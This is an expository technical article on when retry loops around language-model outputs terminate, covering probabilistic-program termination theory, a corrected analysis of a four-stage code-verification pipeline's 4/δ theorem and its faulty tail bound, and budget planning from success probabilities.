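# Almost-Sure Termination of Retry Loops Around Language-Model Outputs

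## What a retry loop is, and three meanings of "it terminates"

A retry loop is a program that calls a language model, checks the output, and calls the model again if the check fails. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next in a text, and ordinary software samples from those probabilities one token at a time. Two calls with the same prompt can therefore return different outputs, so a second call can succeed where the first one failed. Programmers use retry loops for code generation, theorem proving, data extraction, and other jobs where checking an answer is easier than producing a correct one.

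A retry loop in which every call has some chance of passing must eventually stop under some conditions, but not under others. Results for both cases come from research on the *termination* of programs with random choices, which computer scientists have studied since the early 1980s. Termination has more than one meaning for these programs, so a loop can terminate in one sense but not in another.

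### The loop and its parts

Six lines are enough to write it down:

```
history := empty
repeat
    output  := sample from the model, given the task and the history
    history := history + output + the checker's report
until the checker passes the output
return output
```

One pass through the loop is an *attempt*. The *checker* is what determines whether the loop stops, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a parser or a model. The *scaffold* is the ordinary program around the model that builds the prompt, runs the checker and decides whether to make another attempt. Some scaffolds show the model its earlier failures, as this one does, and others discard the history and send the same prompt each time. The *stopping time*, T, is the number of attempts before the loop stops, with T = ∞ for a run that never stops. If every attempt on a given task has the same chance of passing, that chance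 is the *success probability*, p. If the chance changes between attempts, the *conditional success probability*, p_n, is the chance that attempt n passes, given that all earlier attempts failed.

*Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes a loop of this kind for mathematical proofs about software. A coding agent proposes a proof, and Coq, a program that checks proofs step by step, accepts or rejects it. After a rejection, the scaffold returns the failing step, the error message and the unproved goal to the agent, which tries again. The loop stops when Coq accepts a proof or the retry budget runs out.

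Other loops have much weaker checkers. Anthropic's *Ralph Loop*, a plugin for the company's Claude models, feeds the same prompt back in whenever the session is about to end and keeps the file changes from earlier rounds. It stops when Claude prints an agreed phrase, for instance "DONE", or when the count of rounds reaches a limit, so the checker is a search for a phrase in the model's own output. The technique goes back to a line of shell script by the software engineer Geoffrey Huntley, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *what is loop engineering* reprints:

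```
while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done
```

Here there is no checker at all. The condition `:` is always true, and the loop runs until somebody kills it.

### Demonic and probabilistic choice

A proof about the loop must assume something about what the model can return. The most cautious assumption is that it can return any output. *Proof rules for probabilistic loops* (Morgan, 1996) uses the standard name for this, *demonic* choice, which means that users of the program can't control the choice and nobody can predict anything about it. A property of the program then counts as proved only if it holds for every possible choice, including any an opponent would make.

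Several recent systems for verifying AI agents treat the model this way. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, translates a scaffold's decision logic into a circuit and leaves the model's proposal as a free input. A proof then covers every output the model could give, including one that follows instructions an attacker has planted in a tool's result. Metere (2026), in *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills*, likewise assumes an adversarial oracle and leaves the model's weights and sampling out of the analysis. This works very well for safety properties, which rule out some bad event, because a scaffold that blocks a forbidden call does so whatever the model proposes.

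Termination is a different kind of property because it requires something good to happen eventually. An opponent who picks the outputs can pick a failing one every time, and then the loop runs forever. The scaffold can prevent this only by limiting the number of attempts, because the model could produce an endless run of failures.

The alternative is *probabilistic* choice, in which the outcome is drawn at random from a stated distribution. Kozen's work in the 1980s replaced demonic choice with probabilistic choice, and Morgan's group later built a logic that has both. *A New Proof Rule for Almost-Sure Termination* (McIver, Morgan and colleagues, 2018) gives the rule for each. When a program chooses between two continuations, the guaranteed probability of reaching a goal is the smaller of the two continuations' probabilities if the choice is demonic, and their average, weighted by the branch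 probabilities, if it is probabilistic.

Both rules apply directly to the retry loop. Let x be the guaranteed probability that the loop stops, and suppose that the scaffold discards the history. An attempt either passes, which is worth 1, or fails and leaves the loop where it began, which is worth x:

```
demonic:        x = min(1, x)
probabilistic:  x = p·1 + (1 − p)·x
```

Every number between 0 and 1 solves the demonic equation. The theory takes the smallest solution, 0, because it counts only runs that stop after finitely many rounds. The probabilistic equation reduces to p·x = p, and for any p above zero its only solution is x = 1. So the guaranteed probability that the same six lines stop is either 0 or 1, depending on whether the proof treats the model's outputs as demonic or probabilistic.

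The better answer requires someone to justify the distribution. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) covers uses of both treatments. Some work puts the model into a finite-state machine as a nondeterministic oracle, while a system called ProbGuard represents an agent's runs as a Markov chain, a process that moves between states at random with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

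### Certain, almost-sure and positive almost-sure termination

Benjamin Kaminski's chapter *Probabilistic Termination* uses three one-line loops to distinguish three meanings of "termination". In each loop, x starts as a positive whole number and a fair coin flip determines which of two updates runs.

```
countdown:  while x > 0:   x := x − 1   or   x := x − 2
skip:       while x > 0:   x := x − 1   or   do nothing
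walk:       while x > 0:   x := x − 1   or   x := x + 1
```

The countdown loop terminates *certainly*, meaning every possible run stops. The coin affects how long the run takes, but x falls on every pass, so x passes are always enough.

The skip loop never stops if the coin lands on "do nothing" every time, but that run has probability zero. A program terminates *almost surely* if its endless runs have total probability zero. *New Approaches for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs* (Huang, Fu and Chatterjee, 2018) writes this as P(T < ∞) = 1. The skip loop also has the stronger property of *positive almost-sure termination*: the expected number of steps before it stops is finite. Each reduction of x takes two passes on average, so starting from x = 10 the loop takes 20 passes on average.

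The walk terminates almost surely but not positively. Let h be the probability that x ever gets one lower than it is now. Half the time this happens on the next step, and the other half x goes up and must then come down by two, so h = ½ + ½h². This rearranges to (h − 1)² = 0, so h = 1. Now let m be the expected number of steps to get one lower. The same reasoning gives m = 1 + ½·2m = 1 + m, which no finite number satisfies. Of runs that start at x = 1, about 8% are still going after 100 steps and about 0.8% after 10,000. The probability that the skip loop is still going after 100 steps from x = 1 is 2^−100.

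The word "positive" comes from Bournez and Garnier, who borrowed it from the theory of Markov chains, where a state is positive recurrent if the process returns to it with probability one and in finite expected time. A finite expected time implies almost-sure termination, because any nonzero chance of an endless run would make the expected time infinite. The walk shows that the converse fails. Huang, Fu and colleagues, in *Modular Verification for Almost-Sure Termination of Probabilistic Programs*, give practical cases where almost-sure termination is the most one can hope to prove, including random grammars in language processing and random walks in robot planning.

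Certain termination is the strongest of the three if each step has only finitely many outcomes, as a model call does when its output length is capped. If a step can have infinitely many outcomes, a program can stop on every run and still have an infinite expected running time. An example is a program that draws a positive whole number n with probability proportional to 1/n² and then counts down from n, because the average of such an n is infinite.

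### Independent attempts with a fixed chance

The retry loop with p = ½ is the skip loop started at x = 1. For a general p, suppose that the attempts are independent, as when the scaffold sends the same prompt each time and the sampler draws afresh. The loop is still running after n attempts only if all n failed, so

P(T > n) = (1 − p)^n.

For any p above zero this goes to 0 as n grows, and the loop terminates almost surely. The expected stopping time is the sum of P(T > n) over n = 0, 1, 2 and so on, because each attempt that takes place adds one to the count. That is a geometric series:

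E[T] = 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … = 1/p.

Termination is therefore also positive. With p = 0.2, the loop takes five attempts on average, and about 11% of runs need more than ten. With p = 0.01, the average is 100, and a scaffold must allow 688 attempts to succeed in 999 runs out of 1,000. With p equal to one in a billion, the average is a billion model calls. The loop terminates with probability one in all three cases, so we can't infer from that alone how many model calls it will need.

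The calculation also gives the distribution of the loop's output. If the model produces a particular passing output y with probability q(y), the loop returns y with probability q(y)·(1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …) = q(y)/p. This is the model's distribution, restricted to passing outputs and rescaled to add up to one. This simple kind of retry loop therefore leaves the relative probabilities of passing outputs unchanged. *Probabilistic While*, an entry in a public archive of computer-checked proofs, proves the general fact that repeated sampling implements conditioning.

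### A floor in place of independence

Few interesting loops have independent attempts. The Coq loop shows the agent its errors, and the Ralph loop keeps the files that earlier rounds left behind, so each attempt affects the next. The argument still holds without independence if there is a *uniform floor*, a fixed number ε > 0 such that every attempt passes with probability at least ε, whatever has happened before.

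To reach attempt n + 1 and fail it, the loop must have failed n times and then fail once more. Therefore

P(T > n + 1) = P(T > n) · (1 − p_{n+1}) ≤ P(T > n) · (1 − ε).

The conditional success probability p_{n+1} is an average over all the histories with n failures, and since each of those histories gives at least ε, so does their average. Before the first attempt P(T > 0) = 1, and applying the inequality n times gives

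P(T > n) ≤ (1 − ε)^n,

and, by the same sum as before, E[T] ≤ 1/ε. Suppose that an agent passes with probability 0.3 on its first attempt, 0.5 after a helpful error message, and 0.05 once it has settled on a wrong idea. If 0.05 is the lowest value over all possible histories, the loop needs at most 20 attempts on average, and the chance that it outlasts 100 is below 0.6%. Nobody needs to know how the errors influence the agent.

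The floor ε on the probability of passing is a compromise between the demonic and the probabilistic view. McIver and colleagues note that a language with both demonic and probabilistic choice can express "with probability no less than". In the retry loop, an opponent who sees the full history may choose a new output distribution for the model before each attempt, as long as passing outputs have total probability at least ε. The loop still terminates almost surely against such an opponent.

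### The zero-one law and finite chains

A loop can terminate almost surely even without a fixed minimum chance of stopping on every attempt. A weaker condition goes back to *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs* (Hart, Sharir and Pnueli, 1982; full paper 1983), which studies several processes that run at once and may flip coins. Morgan credits Hart, Sharir and Pnueli with a zero-one law. Applied to a loop, the law says that if the chance of *eventually* stopping is at least some fixed ε > 0 from every state the running loop can reach, then the loop stops with probability one. The infimum of that chance over those states is therefore either 0 or 1. Morgan remarks that a fixed minimum chance of stopping immediately is a much stronger assumption, from which the conclusion is obvious.

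The law has a short proof, at least when all the choices are probabilistic. For each state there is a number of steps within which the loop stops with probability at least ε/2. If the loop is still running after that many steps, it is in a state with its own such number, and it again stops within that many steps with probability at least ε/2. The probability of outlasting k such stretches is at most (1 − ε/2)^k, which goes to zero as k grows. But the stretches can grow longer without limit, so the law does not bound the expected time. For example, the walk reaches zero with probability one from every x, but its expected time to do so is infinite.

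Morgan's 1996 paper proved the law inside a program logic that allows demonic choice, and McIver and Morgan included it in their 2005 book, which is why *Probabilistic Termination* attributes it to both. Later proof systems also use it. *Sound and Complete Proof Rules for Probabilistic Termination* (2024) uses it in the form of a minimum probability of termination from every reachable state. *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* (2024) expresses the chance of never stopping as the product of the chances of continuing in each round, and this product must shrink to zero.

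McIver and Morgan also derived a more practical rule, in which one finds a whole-number measure of the distance to the end that stays between two fixed bounds and falls with probability at least ε on each pass. If the bounds are H − L apart, then H − L falls in a row finish the job, with probability at least ε^(H−L), and the zero-one law does the rest. (A ranking supermartingale, a related device, requires the measure to fall on average by a fixed amount.)

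A Markov chain with finitely many states stops almost surely if and only if, from every state it can reach, some sequence of possible transitions leads to a stopped state. If the chain can reach a state with no such path, it does so with positive probability and then never stops. For the converse, suppose every reachable state has such a path, and let N be the number of states. Each reachable state then has a path of at most N steps to a stopped state, and the chain follows that path with positive probability. Let m be the smallest of these probabilities, which is positive because there are finitely many of them. In every block of N steps, the chain stops with probability at least m if it is still running, so P(T > kN) ≤ (1 − m)^k and E[T] ≤ N/m. Changing the transition probabilities changes m and the waiting time, but it cannot change whether the chain stops almost surely unless a probability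 becomes zero or ceases to be zero. Hart and colleagues proved their version for processes under any fair schedule, and they pointed out that their method depends on the topology of the transitions and not on the values of the probabilities.

Morgan's example of a gambler who doubles the stake after every loss until winning shows a loop that does not terminate almost surely. A gambler who starts with a capital of 3 can lose bets of 1 and 2 and be unable to place the next one, in which case the program loops forever. The program terminates with probability ¾ if the coin is fair, and with probability 0.9999 if the gambler wins 99% of bets. The probability stays below one unless the gambler is certain to win, because two losses in a row remain possible.

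With infinitely many states, termination can depend on the exact probabilities, even when the possible transitions stay the same. Another of Morgan's programs has a counter n that goes down with probability p and up otherwise. If p is at least ½, the counter reaches zero with probability one. If p is smaller, it reaches zero only with probability (p/(1 − p))^n, which is less than 2% for n = 10 and p = 0.4. The finite proof fails here because a chance that is positive in every state need not be at least m in every state. McIver and Morgan give the example of 1/n², which is never zero but gets arbitrarily close to it as n grows.

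A retry loop can have finitely or infinitely many states. If the scaffold keeps adding failures to the history without limit, there are infinitely many states, and the chance of success can be positive on every attempt without having a positive floor. If the scaffold cuts the history to a fixed window of text, and everything else the loop stores is also finite, the chain is finite, and a positive chance of success from every state implies a positive floor. That floor may still be too small to help predict when the loop will end. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of 1,000 tokens has 10^5000 possible contents, and the chance of success could be tiny for some of them.

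### What the guarantee assumes

The step from a floor to a stopping loop is short and leaves little to dispute, so any doubt about a real loop falls on its premises:

1. The chance of success is positive. At least one passing output must have a probability above zero under the sampler actually in use, and some samplers discard unlikely tokens altogether.

2. The chance has a uniform floor. It may rise and fall with the history, but it may not drift towards zero as failures pile up.

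3. Each model call halts, and so does each check. T counts attempts, and an attempt that never ends leaves the loop stuck with T undecided. The Coq scaffold has a timeout on every proof step for this reason.

4. The checker is correct. The theorem is about passing the check, and it carries over to being right only as far as the checker does. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) prefers compilers and test suites to a model acting as judge, partly because such a judge may score identical outputs differently from one run to the next. If a wrong output has a fresh chance of acceptance each time it comes up, the uniform-floor rule applies to wrong outputs as well.

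5. The environment is passive. Nothing outside the loop may alter the task, the tools or the checker in response to what the model does. An environment that can react brings demonic choice back in, and the floor then has to hold against every reaction open to it.

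## A four-stage code-verification pipeline and its 4/δ theorem

A program can pass all its tests and still fail on an untested input. Formal verification aims to close this gap by proving mathematically that the program meets a written specification. Some research groups now have a language model draft the program and parts of the proof while conventional software checks them. A draft must satisfy one checker before it goes on to the next, so the retry loop becomes a sequence of loops. Dantas, Cordeiro, Sun and Junior published a theorem about a four-stage sequence in December 2025. If each stage passes with the same probability δ on every attempt, the pipeline finishes with probability one and needs 4/δ attempts on average.

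### The pipeline as a Markov chain

The stages are code generation, compilation, invariant synthesis and SMT solving. The model first writes a program, and a compiler accepts or rejects it. The model then proposes *loop invariants*, statements that hold at the start of every pass through a loop. A verifier needs them because it can't follow a loop through an unlimited number of passes. Finally, an SMT solver, which searches for values that satisfy a logical formula, looks for a run that violates the specification. If it finds one, the scaffold can show that run to the model. If it proves that none exists, the program counts as verified. Dantas and colleagues intend to use ESBMC as the verifier, which translates C and C++ programs into formulas for the solver.

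Their model of the pipeline has five states. The states s1 to s4 stand for the four stages, and s5 means "verified". An attempt at the current stage passes with probability δ, which moves the chain one state forward, or fails with probability 1 − δ, which leaves it where it is. Each row of the transition matrix is the current state and each column the next one:

```
         s1     s2     s3     s4     s5
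s1      1−δ     δ      0      0      0
s2       0     1−δ     δ      0      0
s3       0      0     1−δ     δ      0
s4       0      0      0     1−δ     δ
s5       0      0      0      0      1
```

This Markov chain is *absorbing* because it cannot leave state s5 and can reach s5 from every other state. The other states are called *transient*.

The zeros below the diagonal mean that the pipeline never returns to an earlier stage. This is a strong assumption for these four stages. A compiler that rejects a program once will reject it again, so retrying compilation makes sense only if the model edits the code first. An SMT solver also tends to give the same answer on the same formula. A failure in the last stage often requires a new invariant or a new program. That change may break something that had already passed, and a loop that can undo its progress needs a different proof.

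### Absorption and the expected number of attempts

From state s_i, the chain passes all its remaining stages in a row with probability δ^(5−i). If δ > 0, this probability is positive for every i, so the chain reaches s5 with probability one by the rule for finite chains.

With blocks of four attempts, the same rule bounds the expected time by 4/δ⁴, but this is a very poor bound: 64 when δ = 0.5. Dantas and colleagues get the exact value by splitting the stopping time, which they call τ, into the attempts spent in each stage:

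τ = M₁ + M₂ + M₃ + M₄.

Each stage is a simple retry loop with success probability δ, so each M_j has mean 1/δ. The mean of a sum is the sum of the means, so E[τ] = 4/δ. With δ = 0.5, the pipeline takes eight attempts on average.

The standard matrix method for absorbing chains gives the same answer and is more useful when the chain has a less convenient shape. Let Q be the part of the transition matrix that covers s1 to s4, and let N = (I − Q)^−1, where I is the identity matrix. Entry (i, j) of N is the expected number of attempts that the chain spends in s_j if it starts in s_i. For this pipeline,

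```
            1  1  1  1
N = (1/δ) · 0  1  1  1
            0  0  1  1
            0  0  0  1
```

and the first row adds up to 4/δ.

Nothing in the argument requires four stages or equal probabilities. If stage i passes with probability δ_i, the expected number of attempts is

E[τ] = 1/δ₁ + 1/δ₂ + … + 1/δ_n.

The hardest stage dominates this sum. With probabilities 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the average is 13.3 attempts, and the last stage accounts for ten of them. Someone who averaged the four probabilities to 0.7 and then applied the theorem would expect 5.7. Raising the three easy stages to certainty saves a third of an attempt, while raising the hard one from 0.1 to 0.2 saves five. (Averaging δ over tasks of different difficulty understates the wait for the same reason.)

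The success probabilities needn't be constant either. If every attempt succeeds with probability at least δ, each stage takes at most 1/δ attempts on average, so E[τ] ≤ 4/δ. Dantas and colleagues sometimes state their result as this inequality and sometimes as an equality. The equality holds under their assumption that δ is constant.

Elsewhere the same paper gives a different exact mean for the chain, (4 − 3δ)/δ, and treats 4/δ as a conservative bound on it. At δ = 0.5 this formula gives 5, while the theorem gives 8. The formula can't be right for the matrix above, because a run needs at least one attempt at each of the four stages, and (4 − 3δ)/δ falls below 4 when δ exceeds 4/7. It would be correct if a step ended only with a failure or the final verification, so that several passes in a row counted as one step.

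### What the 90,000 trials tested

The paper backs the theorem with 90,000 simulated trials, 10,000 for each value of δ from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1. Every trial reached verification, and the average number of attempts was within 0.6% of 4/δ at every setting. At δ = 0.1, for example, the average was 39.876, compared with a predicted 40.

In each trial, the program drew four random numbers from the geometric distribution with parameter δ, the distribution of attempts in a simple retry loop, and added them up. The theorem follows from assuming that the four stages behave this way. No trial involved a language model, a compiler or a solver, and all 90,000 trials ran in about a tenth of a second. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge in their discussion of limitations that tests with real models are still to come, but their summary of findings presents the results as support for using such pipelines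 in production.

The perfect success rate is even less informative than the averages. A trial counted as a success if it ended within 1,000 steps. At δ = 0.1, the hardest setting, the sum of four geometric draws exceeds 1,000 with a probability of about 4 in 10^41, so failure was not a realistic outcome. No trial could run forever, because each draw is a finite number.

The small differences between the simulated averages and 4/δ are sampling noise. The paper defines a "conservative factor", the predicted mean divided by the simulated one, and takes a value of at least 1 as a sign that 4/δ is a safe upper bound. The factor is above 1 at five settings and below 1 at four, as expected if 4/δ is the mean itself. At δ = 0.5 the simulated average was 8.012, which is consistent with 4/δ = 8 and rules out the paper's conflicting formula, which gives 5.

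The 90,000 trials simulate the same process that the theorem describes, so they can expose mistakes in the algebra or the code but can't validate the model against the behaviour of real language models. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) explicitly notes this limit for a similar check of a formula for how often errors corrupt an agent pipeline. That check covers 72 combinations of error rates and catch rates, with 200,000 simulated units for each, and the largest discrepancy is 0.0029.

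Dantas and colleagues also use the trials to divide pipelines into three zones: marginal for δ below 0.3, practical from 0.3 to 0.6, and high-performance above that. They describe a phase transition near 0.3, where the spread of running times collapses. But the standard deviation of τ is 2√(1 − δ)/δ, which falls smoothly through 0.3, quickly at first and then more slowly. It is 19.0, 8.9, 5.6 and 3.9 at δ = 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The zones are therefore a convention about how much waiting is acceptable.

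### Where the values of δ come from

To connect the theorem with real systems, the paper lists seven values of δ from earlier publications:

| Task and system | δ |
|---|---|
| Loop invariants, CodeLlama-34b-Instruct | 0.360 |
| Whole proofs in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, Baldur | 0.479 |
| Repair of security flaws, GPT-4 | 0.543 |
| Proofs in Isabelle/HOL, Baldur combined with Thor | 0.657 |
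| Loop invariants, several language models | 0.780 |
| Program specifications, AutoSpec | 0.790 |
| Checkable statements about hardware designs, AssertLLM | 0.880 |

These values come from different systems on different benchmarks. None measures the four stages in one pipeline, and there is no value for compilation or SMT solving as separate stages. Some aren't rates for a single attempt by a single system. The CodeLlama entry involves 15 candidate invariants, and the 0.657 comes from two provers working together.

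More seriously, a benchmark score is usually the share of tasks that a system solves, while δ in the theorem is the chance that another attempt succeeds on a single task. Baldur's score would be 0.479 if every theorem had a 47.9% chance of being proved on each attempt, but also if Baldur always proved 47.9% of the theorems and never proved the rest. In the first case, a retry loop around Baldur takes 2.1 attempts on average. In the second, it either stops after one attempt or runs forever. Anyone who wants to use the theorem must therefore measure success on retries, not just on first attempts.

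Retries may also behave differently from first attempts, even on the same task. Dantas and colleagues accept that δ may drift as the model's context fills up, and they interpret their constant as an average capability. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) provides some practical evidence of such drift. Its proving loop stops after twelve dollars of model calls because the reasoning tended to diverge beyond that point.

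Their proposed remedy is a monitor that tracks the recent success rate and, when it drops below 0.3, clears the context or raises the sampling temperature (a setting that makes unlikely tokens more probable). This could well help, but it doesn't restore the guarantee by itself. The reset has to bring the chance of success back above some fixed floor, which is hard to confirm from the recent success rate. For example, twenty failures in a row are certain if δ is zero, but they also happen about 5% of the time if δ is 0.14.

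### The tail bound is wrong

An average is a poor basis for a timeout, since many runs take longer than average. With δ = 0.5 the mean is eight attempts, and 36% of runs need more. The theorem therefore has a third part, a bound on the probability of a long run:

P(τ > k) ≤ α(1 − δ)^k, where α is the norm of N.

Dantas and colleagues recommend this bound for setting timeouts in safety-critical systems, but computing the tail exactly shows that it is false.

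After k attempts the pipeline is still running if and only if at most three of them passed. The attempts are independent and each passes with probability δ, so the number of passes has the binomial distribution Bin(k, δ), and

P(τ > k) = P(Bin(k, δ) ≤ 3) = Σ C(k, j) δ^j (1 − δ)^(k−j), summed over j = 0, 1, 2, 3.

Here C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose which j of the k attempts passed. For δ = 0.5 and k = 10 the sum is (1 + 10 + 45 + 120)/1024 = 176/1024, or about 17%. The stated bound depends on a norm that the paper doesn't specify. The largest row sum, the most generous of the usual choices, gives α = 4/δ = 8. The bound is then 8/1024, or about 0.8%, which is too small by a factor of 22.

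The proof mistakenly treats Q as a diagonal matrix with every diagonal entry equal to 1 − δ. If Q were diagonal, a pass at any stage would lead directly to "verified", and the pipeline would be a single retry loop. The actual Q also has δ just above the diagonal, for moves from one stage to the next. Those entries add the terms with one, two and three passes to the sum. C(k, 3) grows like k³/6, so the true tail is (1 − δ)^k multiplied by a factor that grows like k³. No constant α can bound that factor. For δ = 0.5, the stated bound is exact at k = 3 and fails at every later k.

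The paper's own simulations also contradict the bound. At δ = 0.1 the 99th percentile was 97 attempts, so about 100 of the 10,000 trials took at least that long, whereas the stated bound would allow about 16. Dantas and colleagues correctly note in their discussion that τ is negative binomial, meaning that it is a sum of independent geometric variables with the same parameter. The binomial formula above is another way to write its tail. They also plot the simulated tails on a logarithmic scale and take the nearly straight lines as confirmation of exponential decay. The tails do decay exponentially in the long run, but the k³ factor bends the lines so gently that they are easy to mistake for lines with the slope that the bound requires.

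The error matters most to somebody who follows the advice about timeouts. Suppose that an engineer wants at most one run in 1,000 to hit the limit:

| δ | Mean, 4/δ | Limit from the stated bound | Runs that would hit it | Correct limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 40 | 101 | 0.7% | 126 |
| 0.3 | 13.3 | 27 | 2.0% | 39 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 13 | 4.6% | 21 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 | 9.9% | 10 |

The stated bound works least well for the most capable models. At δ = 0.8 it gives a limit of six attempts, and almost one run in ten would need more than that, a hundred times as many as the engineer intended.

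### Using the theorem to plan a budget

With the tail corrected, the model is reasonable for planning. If δ is a floor on the chance of passing and the attempts aren't independent, the binomial formula is still an upper bound, because a higher chance of passing can only make a long run less likely. If the stages have different probabilities, the formula is no longer exact, but it is still an upper bound when δ is the smallest of them.

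A planner who wants exact values for unequal stages can use the matrix Q. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) applies the standard formula for this to Markov chains fitted to records of agent runs. The probability of reaching success within d steps is the starting state's entry of

(I − Q^d) N R,

where R lists the chance of moving directly from each transient state to success. For the four-stage pipeline with δ = 0.5 and d = 10, the result is 848/1024, which together with the 176/1024 above makes one. The formula also covers chains that can jump back to an earlier stage or end in failure. Since the transition probabilities come from observed runs, the planner can at least compare the chain with what agents did before relying on its predictions.

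Attempts must also be converted into money. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) proves a version of the theorem with the cost of checking included. With n stages, a perfect checker after each, independent attempts that fail with probability ε, and no attempt limit, the process ends almost surely at an expected cost of

n(1 + c)/(1 − ε),

where c is the cost of one check relative to one model call. For n = 4 and 1 − ε = δ this is 4(1 + c)/δ, so free checks bring back the original theorem. If a check costs five times as much as a model call and δ = 0.5, the pipeline costs as much as 48 model calls on average, and 40 of those pay for checking.

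*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* also considers a checker that looks only at the end of a segment of several stages, so a rejection throws away the whole segment. With four stages in a segment, each try takes the equivalent of 4 + c model calls and succeeds with probability δ⁴, so the expected total is (4 + c)/δ⁴. At δ = 0.5 and c = 0, this is 64 model calls, eight times as many as when every stage is checked. A single check at the end can take less work overall when the model is reliable and each check takes a lot of work. At δ = 0.9 and c = 5, it takes the equivalent of 13.7 model calls, compared with 26.7 for checking every stage. Checking every stage is therefore better mainly when failures are common or checks take little work, as compilation usually does.

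All of these budgets require a value of δ for each stage, measured on the planner's own tasks and on retries as well as first attempts. A planner with records of runs that all went to completion can calculate the average number of attempts directly, without the theorem. The chain is more useful for estimating what the records don't show, such as how much a better model for one stage would reduce the number of attempts, or where to set a limit so that few runs reach it. These estimates depend on a positive lower bound on δ for every task in the workload, including tasks for which no correct program or proof may exist.

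## Sampling from the full output distribution: a guarantee almost any model meets

For many retry loops, we can tell that p is above zero without measuring it. If the sampler uses the full distribution and some acceptable output exists, p is positive because of the way a language model turns its internal scores into probabilities, and the loop terminates almost surely. The same proof holds for a model with random weights, so it gives little reason to run any particular loop.

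### Softmax and positive probability

At each step the model computes a real number, a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The *softmax* function converts the logits z₁, …, z_V into probabilities:

q_i = exp(z_i / t) / (exp(z₁ / t) + … + exp(z_V / t)),

where t > 0 is the sampling temperature. The exponential of a finite number is never zero, so every token gets a positive probability. With t = 1 and three tokens whose logits are 5, 2 and −20, the probabilities are about 0.95, 0.05 and 10^−11.

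The probability of a finite string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, including that of the end-of-output marker, so it is positive if each of those probabilities is positive. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) note in *The Invisible Leash?* that a softmax with finite logits and no excluded tokens gives positive probability to every finite completion that the generation rules permit.

Older language models lacked this property. They estimated probabilities by counting short word sequences in a collection of text, and a sequence that never occurred there got probability zero. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* gives the example of "Moby read a book", an ordinary sentence to which such a model assigns probability zero. A retry loop around that model would never produce it. Researchers fixed this with *smoothing*, which moves some probability to unseen sequences. Models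 that use softmax don't need smoothing for this purpose.

Now let A be the set of strings within the length limit that the checker accepts. The success probability is

p = Σ q(y), summed over all y in A.

If A contains even one string, p is positive, and a loop that samples afresh from the same prompt terminates almost surely. A loop that shows the model its earlier failures also terminates almost surely if one particular string always passes and the largest and smallest logits never differ by more than Δ in any context. Every token then has probability at least e^(−Δ)/V at t = 1, so the probability that an attempt passes has a positive lower bound that is the same for every attempt. For Δ = 30, a vocabulary of 100,000 and a string of 200 tokens, that bound is about 10^−3606.

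Each attempt must also end, which a length limit ensures. Without a limit, a positive chance of stopping at every token doesn't guarantee that the output ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) constructs a model in which this chance is always positive but shrinks so fast that the output may go on forever. The same paper proves that transformers, the usual architecture for large language models, don't have this problem.

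### Random weights pass the same test

The proof also applies to an untrained model, because its logits are finite too. If its logits are all equal and its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, any given 200-token answer has probability 10^−1000, and a retry loop still finds it with probability one. This is the infinite monkey theorem, in which a monkey hitting keys at random eventually types the works of Shakespeare. *Infinity in computable probability* (2011) proves a version with infinitely many monkeys and warns that a real experiment would very probably fail unless both the text and the keyboard were small. On a keyboard with 50 keys, a monkey that makes one six-key attempt per second needs 343 years for an even chance of typing "banana".

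The loop terminates almost surely even before the model is trained, because p is already positive. Training may still raise p from 10^−1000 to 0.9. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, rightly object to comparing language models with monkeys, since a trained model's choices are far from uniform.

A guarantee of termination doesn't require a model. A program that checks every string up to the length limit, one by one, will stop on every run if an accepted string exists, which is a stronger guarantee than the retry loop's. But this program is impractical, because there are about 10^1000 strings of 200 tokens.

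The same problem arises in evaluating reasoning models. Researchers often report Pass@k, the average probability that a model solves a task within k independent attempts. As k grows, Pass@k tends to the share of tasks with p > 0, which Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, call a "trivial statistic". They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values, and it solved all of them within 8,192 attempts. Random guessing among the 30 values would have a 99% chance of solving any one problem within 136 attempts.

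### From p to attempts, time and money

To succeed at least once with probability s, a loop with independent attempts needs

n = ln(1 − s) / ln(1 − p)

attempts, rounded up. For a 99% chance this is ln(0.01)/ln(1 − p), or roughly 4.6/p when p is small. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) uses the formula to estimate how many queries it takes to make a model reproduce a passage from its training data. The paper also compares the formula with actual sampling, using 1,000 outputs for each of 250 Wikipedia passages, and finds that the two agree.

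With p = 10^−6, reaching a 99% chance of success takes about 4.6 million attempts. Run one after another at ten seconds each, they would take 533 days, and at an assumed price of one cent each, they would cost $46,000. The average run takes a million attempts, which would last 116 days and cost $10,000. Running a thousand independent attempts in parallel would reduce the 533 days to about 13 hours, but the 4.6 million attempts would still cost $46,000.

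| p | Attempts for a 99% chance | Time at 10 seconds each | Cost at $0.01 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | 7 minutes | $0.44 |
| 0.01 | 459 | 77 minutes | $4.59 |
| 10^−3 | 4,603 | 13 hours | $46 |
| 10^−6 | 4.6 million | 533 days | $46,000 |
| 10^−9 | 4.6 billion | 1,460 years | $46 million |
| 6 × 10^−61 | 7 × 10^60 | 2 × 10^54 years | $7 × 10^58 |

The last row is the probability of a single 200-token answer whose tokens have probability 0.5 on average, 0.5^200. This is exact if the average is geometric and an upper bound if it is arithmetic. A long answer has a low probability even when each of its tokens is likely. Cooper and colleagues note that 50 tokens with probability 0.9 each have a joint probability of about 0.5%, and 100 such tokens about 0.003%.

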